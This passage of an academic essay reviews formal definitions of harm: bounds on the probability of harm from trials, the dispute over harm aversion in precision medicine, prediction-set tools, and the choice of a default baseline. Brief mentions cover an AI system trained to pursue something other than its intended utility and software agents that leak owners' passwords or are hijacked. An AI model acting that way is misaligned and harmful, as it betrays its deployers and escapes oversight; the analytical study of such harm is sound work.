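Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls *h* the "fraction negatively affected" and proves that data alone almost never determine it, however many people take part. The exceptions are cases where the result of one option is certain. For example, if a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, treatment cannot kill anyone who would have lived. Kallus also gives the example of online services, which often test a new design on a random half of their users. If half the users click under either design,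 the change may affect nobody, or it may make half the users start clicking and the other half stop.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown. A cautious doctor who did this would have to assume that each treatment harms 20 per cent of patients, because the two have the same survival rates, and she would have no reason to prefer treatment 1. Post-mortem examinations might help. If they showed that everyone who died after treatment 1 died of the disease, and that the drug had not made the disease worse, the share harmed by treatment 1 would be zero.

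### Narrowing the range

Kallus shows that information about patients can narrow the bounds. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the trial into two equal groups. Applying the formula to each group and averaging the results gives a narrower range for everyone:

| | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90% | 80% | 10–20% |
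| Negative test | 10% | 80% | 0–10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 5–15% |

The trial now shows that treating everyone would harm at least 5 per cent of patients. If doctors treat only the patients with a negative test, 85 per cent of all patients survive and the share harmed is between zero and 5 per cent. Kallus proves that when each group receives the option that is better for it on average, the data can never show that anyone would have been better off with the other option.

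These calculations treat the survival rates as known, but researchers can only estimate them from a trial. When the estimates take many patient characteristics into account, they usually come from a machine learning model. Kallus designed his method so that most errors in the model make the range too wide rather than make it miss the true value. He tested it on data from a French programme that helps unemployed people find work.

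Records of ordinary medical practice can narrow the range further. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) use bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl derived in 2000 to argue that records and a trial can together provide information about individual responses that neither provides alone. In the hospital described earlier, for example, doctors give treatment 2 only to the 50 patients in every 100 who would die without it. Suppose its patients are like those in the trial, and the treatment works equally well in both places.

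| | The 50 patients whom doctors treat | The 50 patients whom doctors leave untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive under the doctors' choices | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Survive if everyone is treated | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Survive if nobody is treated | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The first row comes from the hospital's records and the last two totals from the trial. The other figures follow by subtraction. If everyone were treated, 80 patients would survive, including 40 whom the doctors already treat. The other 40 survivors must come from the group the doctors do not treat, so treatment would kill ten of that group's 50 members. Treatment cannot harm anyone the doctors already treat, because none of them would survive without it. The share of patients harmed is therefore exactly 10 per cent.

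For treatment 1, the hospital would record 80 survivors instead of 90, and the same subtraction would give a share of zero. The trial and the records together are therefore enough to distinguish the treatments.

The records are informative because the doctors know something about their patients that the researchers don't. This knowledge makes a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients misleading, so statisticians usually regard it as a defect. If the doctors had chosen patients by tossing a coin, the records would add nothing to the trial. Real doctors choose better than a coin toss would but worse than the doctors in the example, so records will often narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure.

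### The dispute in precision medicine

Precision medicine tries to choose treatments to suit individual patients, and statisticians disagree about whether the probability of harm should affect the choice. Mueller and Pearl think it should. Ideally, they think, doctors would treat the patients who would recover with treatment and die without it. Treating someone who would recover anyway is wasteful, and treating someone who would recover only if left untreated is harmful. Doctors cannot tell in advance which group a patient belongs to, so Mueller and Pearl want them to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm, *b* and *h*.

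Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject this approach in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They point out that a patient's individual treatment effect, the difference between her outcomes with and without treatment, remains unknown even after she has recovered or died. More data about other patients will not fully determine *b* and *h* either. They defend standard statistical decision theory, which recommends treatment if it improves the average outcome.

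Beckers and colleagues express the disagreement as a single rule. Treat the patient if and only if

*b* > (1 + λ)*h*

where λ is the harm aversion defined earlier. Mueller and Pearl do not state this rule, but Dawid and Senn read them as suggesting something like it. With λ = 0, it is Dawid and Senn's own rule, because *b* − *h* is the average effect of treatment, which a trial can measure. The probability of harm matters separately only if λ is above zero.

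In the trial described above, *b* is always 0.3 more than *h*, so the rule recommends treatment if λ*h* < 0.3. With λ = 2, *h* must be below 0.15. The trial data are consistent with any value up to 0.2, so they don't show whether the rule recommends treatment. If *h* is 0.2, a doctor who follows the rule withholds the treatment, and 50 patients in 100 survive instead of 80. Dawid and Senn would treat everyone. They can also check their rule by counting deaths, whereas a hospital that tried to limit *h* might never find out whether it had succeeded.

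This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that harm is irrelevant. Courts regularly have to decide whether a patient would have survived without a doctor's mistake, though nobody can observe the answer. A decision also may not require an exact value. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) gives an example in which trial data put the probability of benefit between 0.28 and 0.49 and the probability of harm between 0 and 0.21. With λ = 2, treatment is justified only if the probability of harm is below 0.14, so the data do not settle the decision. But they do justify treatment for anyone whose λ is below 1.33, because even a 0.21 probability of harm would then be acceptable.

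The paper applies the same reasoning to an example that Dawid and Senn used to show that *h* can remain unknown even when researchers combine a trial with observational data. It finds that the bounds justify treatment for any λ up to 2.33. Dawid and Senn assumed that λ was 2, so the bounds justify treatment in their example even though *h* is unknown.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree with Dawid and Senn about how to choose, but they keep the word "harm". In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), they distinguish counterfactual harm, which depends on how each individual would respond to both options, from interventionist harm, which depends only on what experiments can show. Mueller and Pearl replied that a rational decision-maker should not ignore counterfactual harm. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer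 that the two analyses always give the same result about whether there is harm, so people on both sides will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The hospital example gives their answer some support. The calculation from its records seemed to require counterfactual reasoning, but researchers could find the same problem in a trial by asking doctors which patients they would treat and then assigning treatment at random. Among patients the doctors would not treat, everyone left untreated would survive, compared with only 80 per cent of those treated. Treatment therefore causes this group interventionist harm, because it makes them worse off on average. The counterfactual and interventionist analyses both favour leaving them untreated.

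They would still disagree about a treatment with *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2 if no test or doctor could identify the patients it would kill. A doctor with λ = 2 would withhold it, and one with λ = 0 would give it to everyone. More data could not resolve this disagreement, because both doctors may accept the same values of *b* and *h*.

Writing the rule as a utility function helps show what they disagree about. Saving a patient who would have died scores 1, killing one who would have lived scores −(1 + λ), and making no difference scores 0. This is a counterfactual utility because the value of an outcome depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) is an attempt to give such choices a basis in decision theory. But a patient who dies is no better off if the disease would have killed her anyway. So if λ is above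 zero, the extra weight seems to represent an ethical view about killing, or a patient's preference about how she dies, and not an additional loss of life.

### Experts who use prediction sets

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to software that helps people classify things. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied a tool that uses a classifier to produce a short list of likely answers for each case, called a prediction set, from which an expert must choose. The tool causes harm when an expert errs with it but would have been right without it.

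Their definition differs slightly from that of Richens and colleagues. It compares the answers experts actually gave alone to those they would have given with the tool, so researchers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the tool.

An expert who would have found the correct answer alone is certain to be wrong if the list omits it. Harm is harder to measure when the list includes the correct answer, since a shorter list might still mislead someone. Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions about these cases.

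**Counterfactual monotonicity** is the assumption that an expert who would choose correctly from a longer list would also choose correctly from any shorter list that still contains the right answer. The harm is then the share of cases in which the expert was right without the list and the list omits the right answer. Nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns the same decision made under two different conditions.

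**Interventional monotonicity** assumes that experts are at least as likely to choose correctly from the shorter list as from the longer one. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different people, but the assumption gives only a range for the number of cases harmed. Suppose an expert working alone classifies 77 of 100 images correctly, and the list omits the right answer for two of those 77 and for three of the other 23. The tool harms at least the first two. On the other 95 images, the expert made 20 errors alone and should make no more than 20 with the tool. Those 20 could all be on images the expert classified correctly alone, so the tool may harm up to 22 cases in total.

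Straitouri and colleagues also give a method for keeping average harm below a chosen limit. They use a sample of past decisions to set how many answers the classifier may remove, and allow a margin for the small size of the sample. They tested the method on photographs distorted by noise, each belonging to one of 16 categories. In one dataset, 145 people working alone gave 32,431 answers, and in the other, 2,751 people using prediction sets gave 194,407. The main tests relied on the stronger, untestable assumption.

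On the noisiest images, simulated experts working alone were right 77.1 per cent of the time, while the five classifiers scored between 69.1 and 84.6 per cent. Every tool that removed options caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent, so designers had to choose between more correct answers overall and fewer new mistakes. The finding of some harm does not depend on either assumption, since the lists sometimes left out answers that people had found by themselves. However, the exact trade-off between accuracy and harm depends on which assumption is used, and Straitouri and colleagues report that the range under the weaker one is often wide.

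### What an AI system's behaviour reveals

Researchers may also want to know how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* treats a system's beliefs as probabilities calculated from an internal causal model, which outsiders cannot inspect. It assumes the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in a known environment. The question is then what an observer who knows those effects can infer about the harm the system expects.

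Suppose a medical system knows that 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment and 50 per cent without it. The paper defines the expected harm of treatment as the probability that a patient would survive without treatment and die with it. This probability is *h* again, so a system that knows only the two survival rates could put the expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

The paper's Theorem 6, as printed, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for these figures. This appears to be an error, because that is the range for *a*, the share of patients who would survive either way. The corrected theorem still limits what the system can believe. If only 30 per cent of treated patients survived, a grounded system would have to believe that treatment harms at least 20 per cent of patients.

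Watching the system's choices would not narrow the range, because the paper assumes that the system maximises expected utility. Such a system gives the treatment with 80 per cent survival whether it puts the harm at 0 or at 0.2. Its choice would reveal more if it were known to be harm-averse. With λ = 2, giving the treatment would show that it put the harm below 0.15, but the observer would need to know λ already. The range also becomes less reliable if the system's model is inaccurate, or if training has led the system to pursue something other than the utility that the observer records.

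### What counts as a good outcome

The bounds on *h* depend on a judgement about welfare, even though calculating them requires only a count of who lived and who died. Someone first has to decide that survival is the better outcome and that no other difference between outcomes matters. Richens and colleagues explicitly assume that their patients' preferences depend only on survival. Kallus likewise assumes that an outcome coded 1 is better than one coded 0.

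In his examples, 1 means finding a job for an unemployed person and remaining a user for someone who uses an online service. Remaining a user is good for the company but not always for the user. If someone wastes hours on the service and would be better off leaving, the coding still counts a change that drives him away as a harm. Reversing the two numbers would turn every harm into a benefit without changing any of the data. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify in a similar way by counting all wrong answers as equally harmful. In medicine, mistaking one harmless type of mole for another would then count as much as missing a cancer.

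A two-valued outcome can also hide harm. Suppose the treatment in the trial leaves every survivor permanently deaf. The survival rates are still 80 and 50 per cent, so the formula still gives an upper bound of 20 per cent on the share of patients harmed. But half of all patients would have survived without treatment and kept their hearing. With treatment, they all end up deaf or dead, so the treatment harms exactly 50 per cent of patients. Kallus extends his bounds to outcomes with more than two values, which would allow a researcher to record deafness separately, but the researcher would then have to decide where to place it between full health and death.

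## What sets the default?

Beckers and colleagues compare the case in which Batman does not give Robin the golf clubs with one in which a restaurant customer thinks about leaving a tip and then keeps the money. In both cases, one person could have given another something he would have liked but did not. The causal models are identical, and the utilities can be too, with 1 for receiving the money or the clubs and 0 for not receiving them. But in the United States, waiters almost always receive tips and depend on them for much of their income, so it sounds natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter, while it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed Robin.

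Both formal definitions attribute the difference to the default. If the waiter's default utility is the utility of getting a tip, the harm is 1. If it is the utility of getting no tip, as it might be in a European country where nobody expects tips, the harm is 0. With a default action, the harm is likewise 1 if the default is tipping and 0 if it is not tipping. A change in the background can also make the golf clubs example a case of harm. In Beckers and colleagues' version, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for his clubs.

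A critic can object that this decides the verdict in advance. With two possible actions and two outcomes, there are only two sensible defaults, and each gives a different verdict. Someone who already believes that the customer harmed the waiter will choose the default that gives this result, so the calculation adds nothing.

Both teams regard the freedom to choose the default as a strength. Richens and colleagues compare harm with effectiveness. Nobody can say whether a treatment is effective without knowing whether it is being compared with a placebo or another drug, so they call the explicit choice "a feature rather than a fault". Beckers and colleagues think that when people disagree about harm, a definition should make clear what they disagree about. They accept that anyone applying their definition would need guidelines for choosing the default, but know of no discussion of what those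 guidelines should contain.

These are good reasons to make the default explicit, but they don't show which default to choose. The objection is somewhat weaker if people choose the default before looking at the cases. For instance, a default of 20 per cent of the bill also implies that a customer who leaves 15 per cent after rude service has harmed the waiter by 0.05 on the scale used earlier. Whoever adopts that default must accept the result or give a reason for an exception.

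### Three defaults for one disease

Richens and colleagues compared each of the two treatments with no treatment. They assumed that 50 per cent of patients are robust, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1 and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. These assumptions are also enough to calculate the harm for other default actions.

Suppose the default is treatment 1. Giving no treatment now harms the patients who are neither robust nor resistant, because treatment 1 would have saved them. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, where before it was 0. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are allergic to it and would have survived under treatment 1, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same method works with treatment 2 as the default:

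| | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of no treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm of treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Harm of treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

The middle column addresses the objection that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who can offer only treatment 2 withholds it when her harm aversion, λ, is above 3. If the default is treatment 1, withholding treatment scores 0.5 − 0.3λ and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ, so she prefers treatment 2 however harm-averse she is.

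In the last column, where treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16 and treatment 2 has none. Both treatments save 80 per cent of patients, so a harm-averse doctor chooses treatment 2. Treatment 1 is even strictly harmful in the technical sense, since an alternative has equal expected utility and less harm. Richens and colleagues wanted to explain why doctors prefer treatment 1, but they can do so with their formula only if the default is something other than treatment 2.

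The default can also lead to different amounts of harm for two people who do the same thing. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who ought to give treatment 1 but gives nothing with a passer-by who has no duty of care and also gives nothing. In both cases the patient dies. Their default is treatment 1 for the doctor and no treatment for the passer-by. A patient who died untreated was not robust, so she had a 60 per cent chance of surviving with treatment 1. The doctor's harm is therefore 0.6 and the passer-by's is 0.

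### Inaction

One advantage of using inaction as the default is that it is the same for everyone, whatever their job or local customs. It explains why Batman did not harm Robin, and it corresponds to the placebo group in a drug trial. Some designers of impact measures also compare an AI system's actions with inaction.

But if the default is inaction, people who do nothing can never do harm, because their conduct is the same as the default. The doctor who ignores her patient would harm nobody, and neither would the clerk who keeps Bob's clubs after taking his money. It can also be unclear what counts as inaction. For a self-driving car already travelling along a motorway, it might mean holding its course or switching off the controls, and these could lead to different crashes.

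### The person's earlier state

The default could instead be how the person was before the event. *What it means for an event to harm* defends the view that an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) had already discussed harm as "historical worsening" in connection with the harm principle.

The view handles both of Bradley's cases well. Robin is no worse off than he was before Batman kept the clubs, so he has suffered no harm. Batman was alive before the heart attack and dead after it, and the heart attack caused the change, so it harmed him regardless of the cannonball. The earlier state is also a practical baseline because it actually existed and someone may have recorded it.

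A comparison with the past can miss harms that don't leave people worse off than they were before. If someone prevents the blind patient's operation, she is as blind as she was the day before. A child whose parent keeps her out of school may never know less than she did the previous week. Unruh defends the comparison with the past against its supposed counterexamples and finds it more plausible than the counterfactual one, but she considers it incomplete, so her account adds ill-being as a second kind of harm.

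A person's past can also set the default too low. In the earlier example, Beckers and colleagues lower a patient's default from full health to the level of health his medication maintains, because he has become used to that level. That may be reasonable if he is content. But the same reasoning would imply that the longer a doctor leaves someone in poor health, the less she harms him by continuing to do so.

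A recent definition for AI agents uses the same kind of comparison. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, are concerned with software agents that damage the organisations that deploy them, for example by leaking passwords. The owner is whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. A sequence of actions causes owner-harm if and only if

*U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀)

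and at least one of the actions was a cause of the change from *s*₀ to *s*′. Here *s*₀ is the state of the environment before the actions, *s*′ is the state afterwards, and *U* is the owner's utility. Since the owner may be a company, *U* need not measure any person's welfare.

This definition works well for leaked passwords, because little else is changing at the time, but badly when the owner's situation would have changed anyway. Suppose an agent manages shares worth $100,000 during a crash. It sells them for $70,000, and they would have fallen to $40,000 if it had kept them. The owner has less than before, and the sale contributed to that, so the definition appears to classify the sale as owner-harm even though it saved the owner $30,000.

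Suppose an agent has just made a profit of $50,000 when an attacker takes control of it and diverts $40,000. Compared with before the agent began trading, the owner is $10,000 better off and has suffered no owner-harm. Compared with just before the theft, the owner is $40,000 worse off. Zhang and Jiang's definition gives different answers depending on where the sequence of actions begins, and it contains no rule for choosing the starting point.

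The causal condition in *What it means for an event to harm* helps more with the crash, because one can say the market caused the loss and the agent only reduced it. But the paper deliberately adopts no theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgements about causes. Those judgements may be less reliable for a fund that trades thousands of times a day than for a heart attack.

### Custom

Custom accounts for the difference between the American and European waiters, and an observer can identify the custom without deciding whether tipping is a good practice. People also plan around custom. A waiter who can count on tips may have agreed to a lower wage because of them.

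However, using custom as the default excuses any mistreatment that is common enough. In a town where landlords usually keep their tenants' deposits, a tenant who lost hers would suffer no harm, and one who got hers back would receive a benefit. The default also moves when other people change their behaviour. If most diners start tipping 25 per cent, a customer who has always tipped 20 per cent starts to harm the waiter, although his tip has not changed.

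### Professional standards

A written standard is more definite than a custom, and it lets professionals know in advance what their actions will be compared with. Richens and colleagues consider a standard clinical policy the natural default for measuring the harm of negligent decisions. This default gives the right result for the doctor who fails to provide treatment 1.

The case of the rare allergic reaction, which Beckers and colleagues raised against default actions, is harder to handle with this standard. The doctor followed the guidelines, so the harm under this standard is zero.

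In a version that Richens and colleagues discuss, the guidelines recommend treatment 2 and the patient dies of the reaction. The harm is then 0.5 compared with no treatment and zero compared with the recommended treatment. The first figure measures the drug's effect on the patient, while the second correctly shows that the doctor did no worse than the standard required. A court might need both, but it would be a serious mistake to use the zero to decide whether the patient had suffered an injury.

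The same problem can arise with an automated system. Beckers and colleagues describe software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but sometimes misses an operable tumour. When a patient dies after such a miss, his family points out that a doctor would probably have spotted the tumour. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so one should compare his death only with what could have happened under that policy.

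Suppose that among 1,000 patients with tumours, doctors would miss 100 and the software misses 50, including 20 that doctors would have caught. The software harms 20 patients and benefits 70 if the default is a doctor's reading, but it harms nobody if the default is the software itself. The hospital has a good argument for keeping the software, but the family can accept that argument and still say that their relative was one of the 20 it harmed.

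### What is owed

Many of these judgements seem to depend on what people owe each other. Bob has paid for his clubs, and the doctor has a duty to her patient that the passer-by lacks. Richens and colleagues explain the original golf-clubs case by saying that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob her clubs. If the default is to give people what one owes them, it can require action where inaction would breach a duty, and it does not excuse bad customs.

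This default fails Bradley's "amorality" test because one must know what people owe each other before identifying a harm. It also provides no comparison for earthquakes and diseases, which can harm people but have no obligations.

Political philosophers face the same choice when they interpret Mill's harm principle. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) points out that the principle does too little to protect liberty if any negative effect on a person counts as a harm. Building moral conditions into the concept could reduce the number of effects that count. But he argues that no conception he considers, whether based on welfare or morality, produces a plausible version of the principle.

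### The best available outcome

Comparing each person's outcome with the best one available to them requires only a list of the agent's options and a ranking of their results, not knowledge of customs or duties. Under this default, a doctor who could have cured her patient but does nothing counts as harming the patient.

The best available outcome can fall short of the ideal. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease that surgery can relieve only temporarily. After a successful operation, the patient is still below the default of full health, but their definition does not count the operation as a harm because no other option would have left him better off.

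Yet if the default is the best available outcome, Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs, and anyone who could have made someone else happier harms that person. The problem is more serious in forced organ donation, where a hospital can save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, and using his organs. Let each person's utility be 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and assume that the hospital owes Billy his life but does not owe the patients his organs.

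| Default | Total harm if the hospital kills Billy | Total harm if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Each person gets what the hospital owes them | 1 | 0 |
| Each person remains alive, as now | 1 | 5 |
| Each person gets the best outcome available to them | 1 | 5 |

A hospital that minimised total harm would spare Billy on the first two defaults and kill him on the last two.

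Even a suitable default may not protect Billy if the hospital also counts benefits. Suppose it adds up everyone's utility and subtracts λ times the harm, with inaction as the default. Killing Billy scores 5 − λ and sparing him scores 1, so the hospital kills him if λ is below 4.

### Can a default avoid moral judgement?

Describing a default requires a moral judgement only when the default is based on what is owed. Researchers can describe other defaults by surveying tipping habits, looking up a clinical guideline or measuring a patient's earlier health. But someone must still decide which of these facts to use, and that decision can determine whether the family in the tumour case has a complaint.

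Beckers and colleagues suggest that experiments could help discover the defaults people actually use. They cite Rigoli and colleagues, who gave people choices with identical probabilities and payments but described the context as either low-value or high-value. People chose differently in the two contexts, even though they knew the context did not affect the probabilities. Rigoli and colleagues think the context changed people's utility functions. Beckers and colleagues reply that a change in the default would explain the results equally well, and they propose experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

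Such research could bring a formal definition closer to ordinary thinking, which Beckers and colleagues think is necessary for people to accept policies based on it. But it cannot justify the defaults it finds. For example, tenants who expect to lose their deposits may report a low default, but that would not be a good reason to let landlords keep the money.

Euthanasia is a harder test, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. Suppose, in a simple model, that the doctor either ends the patient's life or lets it continue. Death has a utility of 0, and everyone agrees that continued life in pain would have a utility of 0.2. Euthanasia then does a harm of 0.2 if the default is 1, for good health, but no harm if the default is 0.

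But suppose continued life would have a utility of −0.2. Then the only alternative is worse for the patient than death, and euthanasia does no harm whatever the default is. Changing the default can therefore represent the dispute only if both sides think the patient would be better off alive. Many defenders of euthanasia deny that. Their disagreement with opponents is at least partly about the patient's welfare, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on a default.

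A legislature could set some defaults in advance, for instance by requiring hospitals to measure a drug's harm against no treatment and a doctor's negligence against the guidelines. Judges and engineers could then apply these defaults without making a new moral judgement each time. Choosing the defaults would still involve a moral judgement, but the legislature would make it in public and before knowing who would win a particular case.

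### Actions and levels of welfare

The two kinds of default require different information. A default action is something a person does, such as giving a placebo, and one can specify it without mentioning welfare. The same default action can apply to two patients with quite different values.

A default utility is a position on a particular person's scale of welfare. Consider again the two patients who both value full recovery at 10 and death at 0, but value a permanent limp at 9 and 1 respectively. Suppose a surgeon leaves each of them with a limp when he could have achieved a full recovery. With a default of 5, he has harmed only the second patient, because the first is still above the default. Choosing 5, or giving the patients different defaults, requires already knowing something about how good these outcomes are for them.

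People often specify a default utility by naming an outcome, such as being cured or receiving a 20 per cent tip, rather than choosing a number directly. The named outcome still needs a place in the person's ranking, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the actual outcome was worse.

A definition of harm that uses a default action still requires a judgment about welfare. A causal model might show that a drug left a patient deaf but free of pain, and that with a placebo she would still have her hearing but be in pain. To decide whether the drug harmed her overall, we need to know which outcome is better for her.

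## How much must be known about people's welfare?

Whether the drug that leaves a patient deaf but free of pain harms or benefits her depends on her utility function, even if everyone accepts the causal model and agrees that the placebo is the default action. If being deaf without pain has a utility of 0.6 for her and hearing with pain has 0.4, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a benefit of 0.2. For a patient with these two utilities reversed, it gives a harm of 0.2.

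Suppose that every outcome has the same utility, *c*. Their formula then averages max{0, *c* − *c*}, which is zero whatever the drug does. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, deafness, paralysis and death would also be harmless, because condition H2 requires a contrasting outcome that is better than the actual one, and none exists.

Reversing the sign of every utility has a different effect. The harm formula subtracts actual utility from utility under the default, and the benefit formula does the opposite, so harm and benefit change places:

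max{0, −*U*(default) − (−*U*(actual))} = max{0, *U*(actual) − *U*(default)}

Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 had an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. These two figures swap for patients whose remaining lives would be worse than death by as much as other patients' lives are better than it, even though the drug, the disease and the default action are the same.

If a definition uses a default utility, reversing the utilities means reversing the default too, because it is a point on the same scale. Beckers and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, so harm and benefit again change places. Their proof that harm is hard to compute shows the dependence on utility even more clearly, because it turns any causal claim into a claim about harm just by choosing the utilities and the default. The same method can classify a nurse who opens a window and cools the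 room as doing harm, and no further fact about windows could show that the chosen utilities are wrong.

If a definition of harm compares how well off someone is with how well off they would or should have been, causal facts and a default action are therefore not enough to determine whether an act did harm. Definitions that don't make this comparison need a separate argument. The algebra also doesn't show that the ranking has to be of welfare. The formulas would work just as well with the car manufacturer's profits in place of Bob's utility, but they would then measure harm to the manufacturer.

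### What a ranking can settle

We need only a ranking of utilities to tell whether harm occurred, because conditions H1 to H3 depend on whether one utility is lower than another, not on the size of the difference. Bob's three outcomes had utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, but 1, 0.99 and 0 or 1,000, 7 and −3 would give the same verdicts, provided that the default keeps its place in the ranking.

The default utility also needs a place in this ranking. Steering into the fence harmed Bob if and only if the default lies above his injuries from the fence. Its exact position between those injuries and being unhurt does not affect whether he was harmed.

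A definition that compares outcomes with those of a default action requires even less information about welfare. The causal model supplies the outcome of the default action, and a ranking of outcomes shows which is better. Together they also give the probability of harm. For example, 10 per cent of patients given Treatment 2 die from it but would have lived without it, and this figure is the same for every utility function that ranks survival above death.

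Counting how many people each action harms is not enough to choose between actions, because killing one person would then rank as better than bruising two.

### When the size of a harm matters

Suppose everyone will be healthy under the default, with a utility of 1. Action A kills 10 per cent of people, and death has a utility of 0. Action B injures 30 per cent, and the injury has a utility of *u*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The expected harm per person is

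A: 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1

B: 0.3 × (1 − *u*)

The two are equal when *u* is 2/3.

| Utility of the injury | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B | Less harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.09 | B |
| 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | A |

Health is better than injury and injury is better than death in every row, yet the less harmful action changes. Squaring the utilities also changes which action is less harmful. It leaves 1 and 0 unchanged and turns 0.7 into 0.49, which keeps the order but raises B's expected harm from 0.09 to 0.153. Comparing risky actions by expected harm therefore requires cardinal utility.

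Putting extra weight on harm does not help, because the ranking still changes at 2/3 whatever the harm aversion λ. Neither action can leave anyone better off than the default, so each scores 1 − (1 + λ) × expected harm, and the one with less expected harm always scores higher.

If a definition uses a default utility, that number must be found too. With a default of *d* instead of 1, A's expected harm is 0.1*d* and B's is 0.3(*d* − *u*) for any injury whose utility *u* is below *d*. The ranking then changes at *u* = 2*d*/3. An injury with a utility of 0.6 therefore makes B the less harmful action if the default is 0.8, but A if the default is 1.

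However, the calculation does not require a precise value for *u*. A person for whom an injury has a utility of 2/3 would accept a one-in-three risk of death to be rid of it. Few people would take that risk to avoid a broken leg, so B is clearly less harmful than A when the injury is a broken leg, even if nobody can say whether *u* is 0.9 or 0.95. The answer is much less clear for permanent paralysis.

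### Comparing one person with another

If one policy would harm Ann by 0.4 and another would harm Ben by 0.5, adding up the harms favours the policy that harms Ann. But Ann's utilities would represent her preferences just as well if we doubled them, and the harm to her would then be 0.8. The choices Ann and Ben make about their own lives can't show which scale to use.

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum treats one person's harm of 1 as equal to another's. In their earlier paper, they give each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. This causes no problem when only one person is involved, but in a sum it implies that everyone has the same amount to gain or lose. If health and death were the best and worst outcomes for both a man of 90 and a woman of 20, they would suffer equal harm by dying.

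If one policy does less harm to every person than another, we can choose between them without comparing people. Adding up harms requires only a common unit, not knowledge of whether Ann is better off than Ben, because each harm is a difference between two utilities of the same person. A rule that gave priority to protecting the worst off would also require knowing who is better off.

An average can hide this kind of comparison. Suppose the injury from action B has a utility of 0.9 for half the population and 0.2 for the other half. B's expected harm is then 0.03 for the first group, which is less than A's, and 0.24 for the second, which is more than A's. B's average expected harm is 0.135, so A is less harmful on average. But that average is meaningful only if a loss of 0.1 is as bad for someone in one group as for someone in the other.

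### Rankings with gaps

A definition of harm might need only a partial ranking of outcomes. Decision theorists usually assume completeness, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called this perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and showed that much of the theory does not require it.

The patient with the painful condition may be unable to say whether deafness without pain would be better for her than hearing with pain. It would also be wrong to say that she finds them equally good, because then a slight reduction in the pain should make hearing with pain better, and she may still be unable to choose. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It can be hard to tell whether she has no exact ranking or is merely uncertain what it is, but whoever applies the definition faces the same difficulty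 in both cases.

A set of utility functions can represent a ranking that leaves some options uncompared. One risky option is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences that need not be complete can be represented this way if they satisfy the other usual conditions. A cautious definition of harm could similarly count an act as harmful only if it is harmful on every reasonable utility function.

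Every reasonable function ranks Bob's outcomes in the same order, so the dispute about the car is only about the causal model and the default. Agreement among these functions can also settle comparisons between risky actions. Suppose action C causes the same injury as B, but to 20 per cent of people instead of 30. If *u* could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected harm is between 0.03 and 0.15 for B and between 0.02 and 0.10 for C. These ranges overlap, but C has lower expected harm for every value of *u*, because the same value applies to both actions.

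Knowing only how health, injury and death rank is sometimes enough. Action D, for example, kills 10 per cent of people and injures another 20 per cent.

| | Share who die | Share who die or suffer injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 30% |

D is at least as bad as A and B in both columns and worse than each of them in one, so it has more expected harm than either for every *u* between 0 and 1. But A is worse than B in one column and better in the other, so the ranking alone does not determine which of them has more expected harm. The unanimity rule favours B if the reasonable values of *u* are all above 2/3, and gives no answer if they lie on both sides of 2/3.

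Treating that lack of an answer as a finding of no harm would be dangerous. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to value the patient's situation, one giving more weight to hearing and the other to comfort.

| | Hearing, moderate pain | Deaf, no pain | Hearing, slightly worse pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on hearing | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
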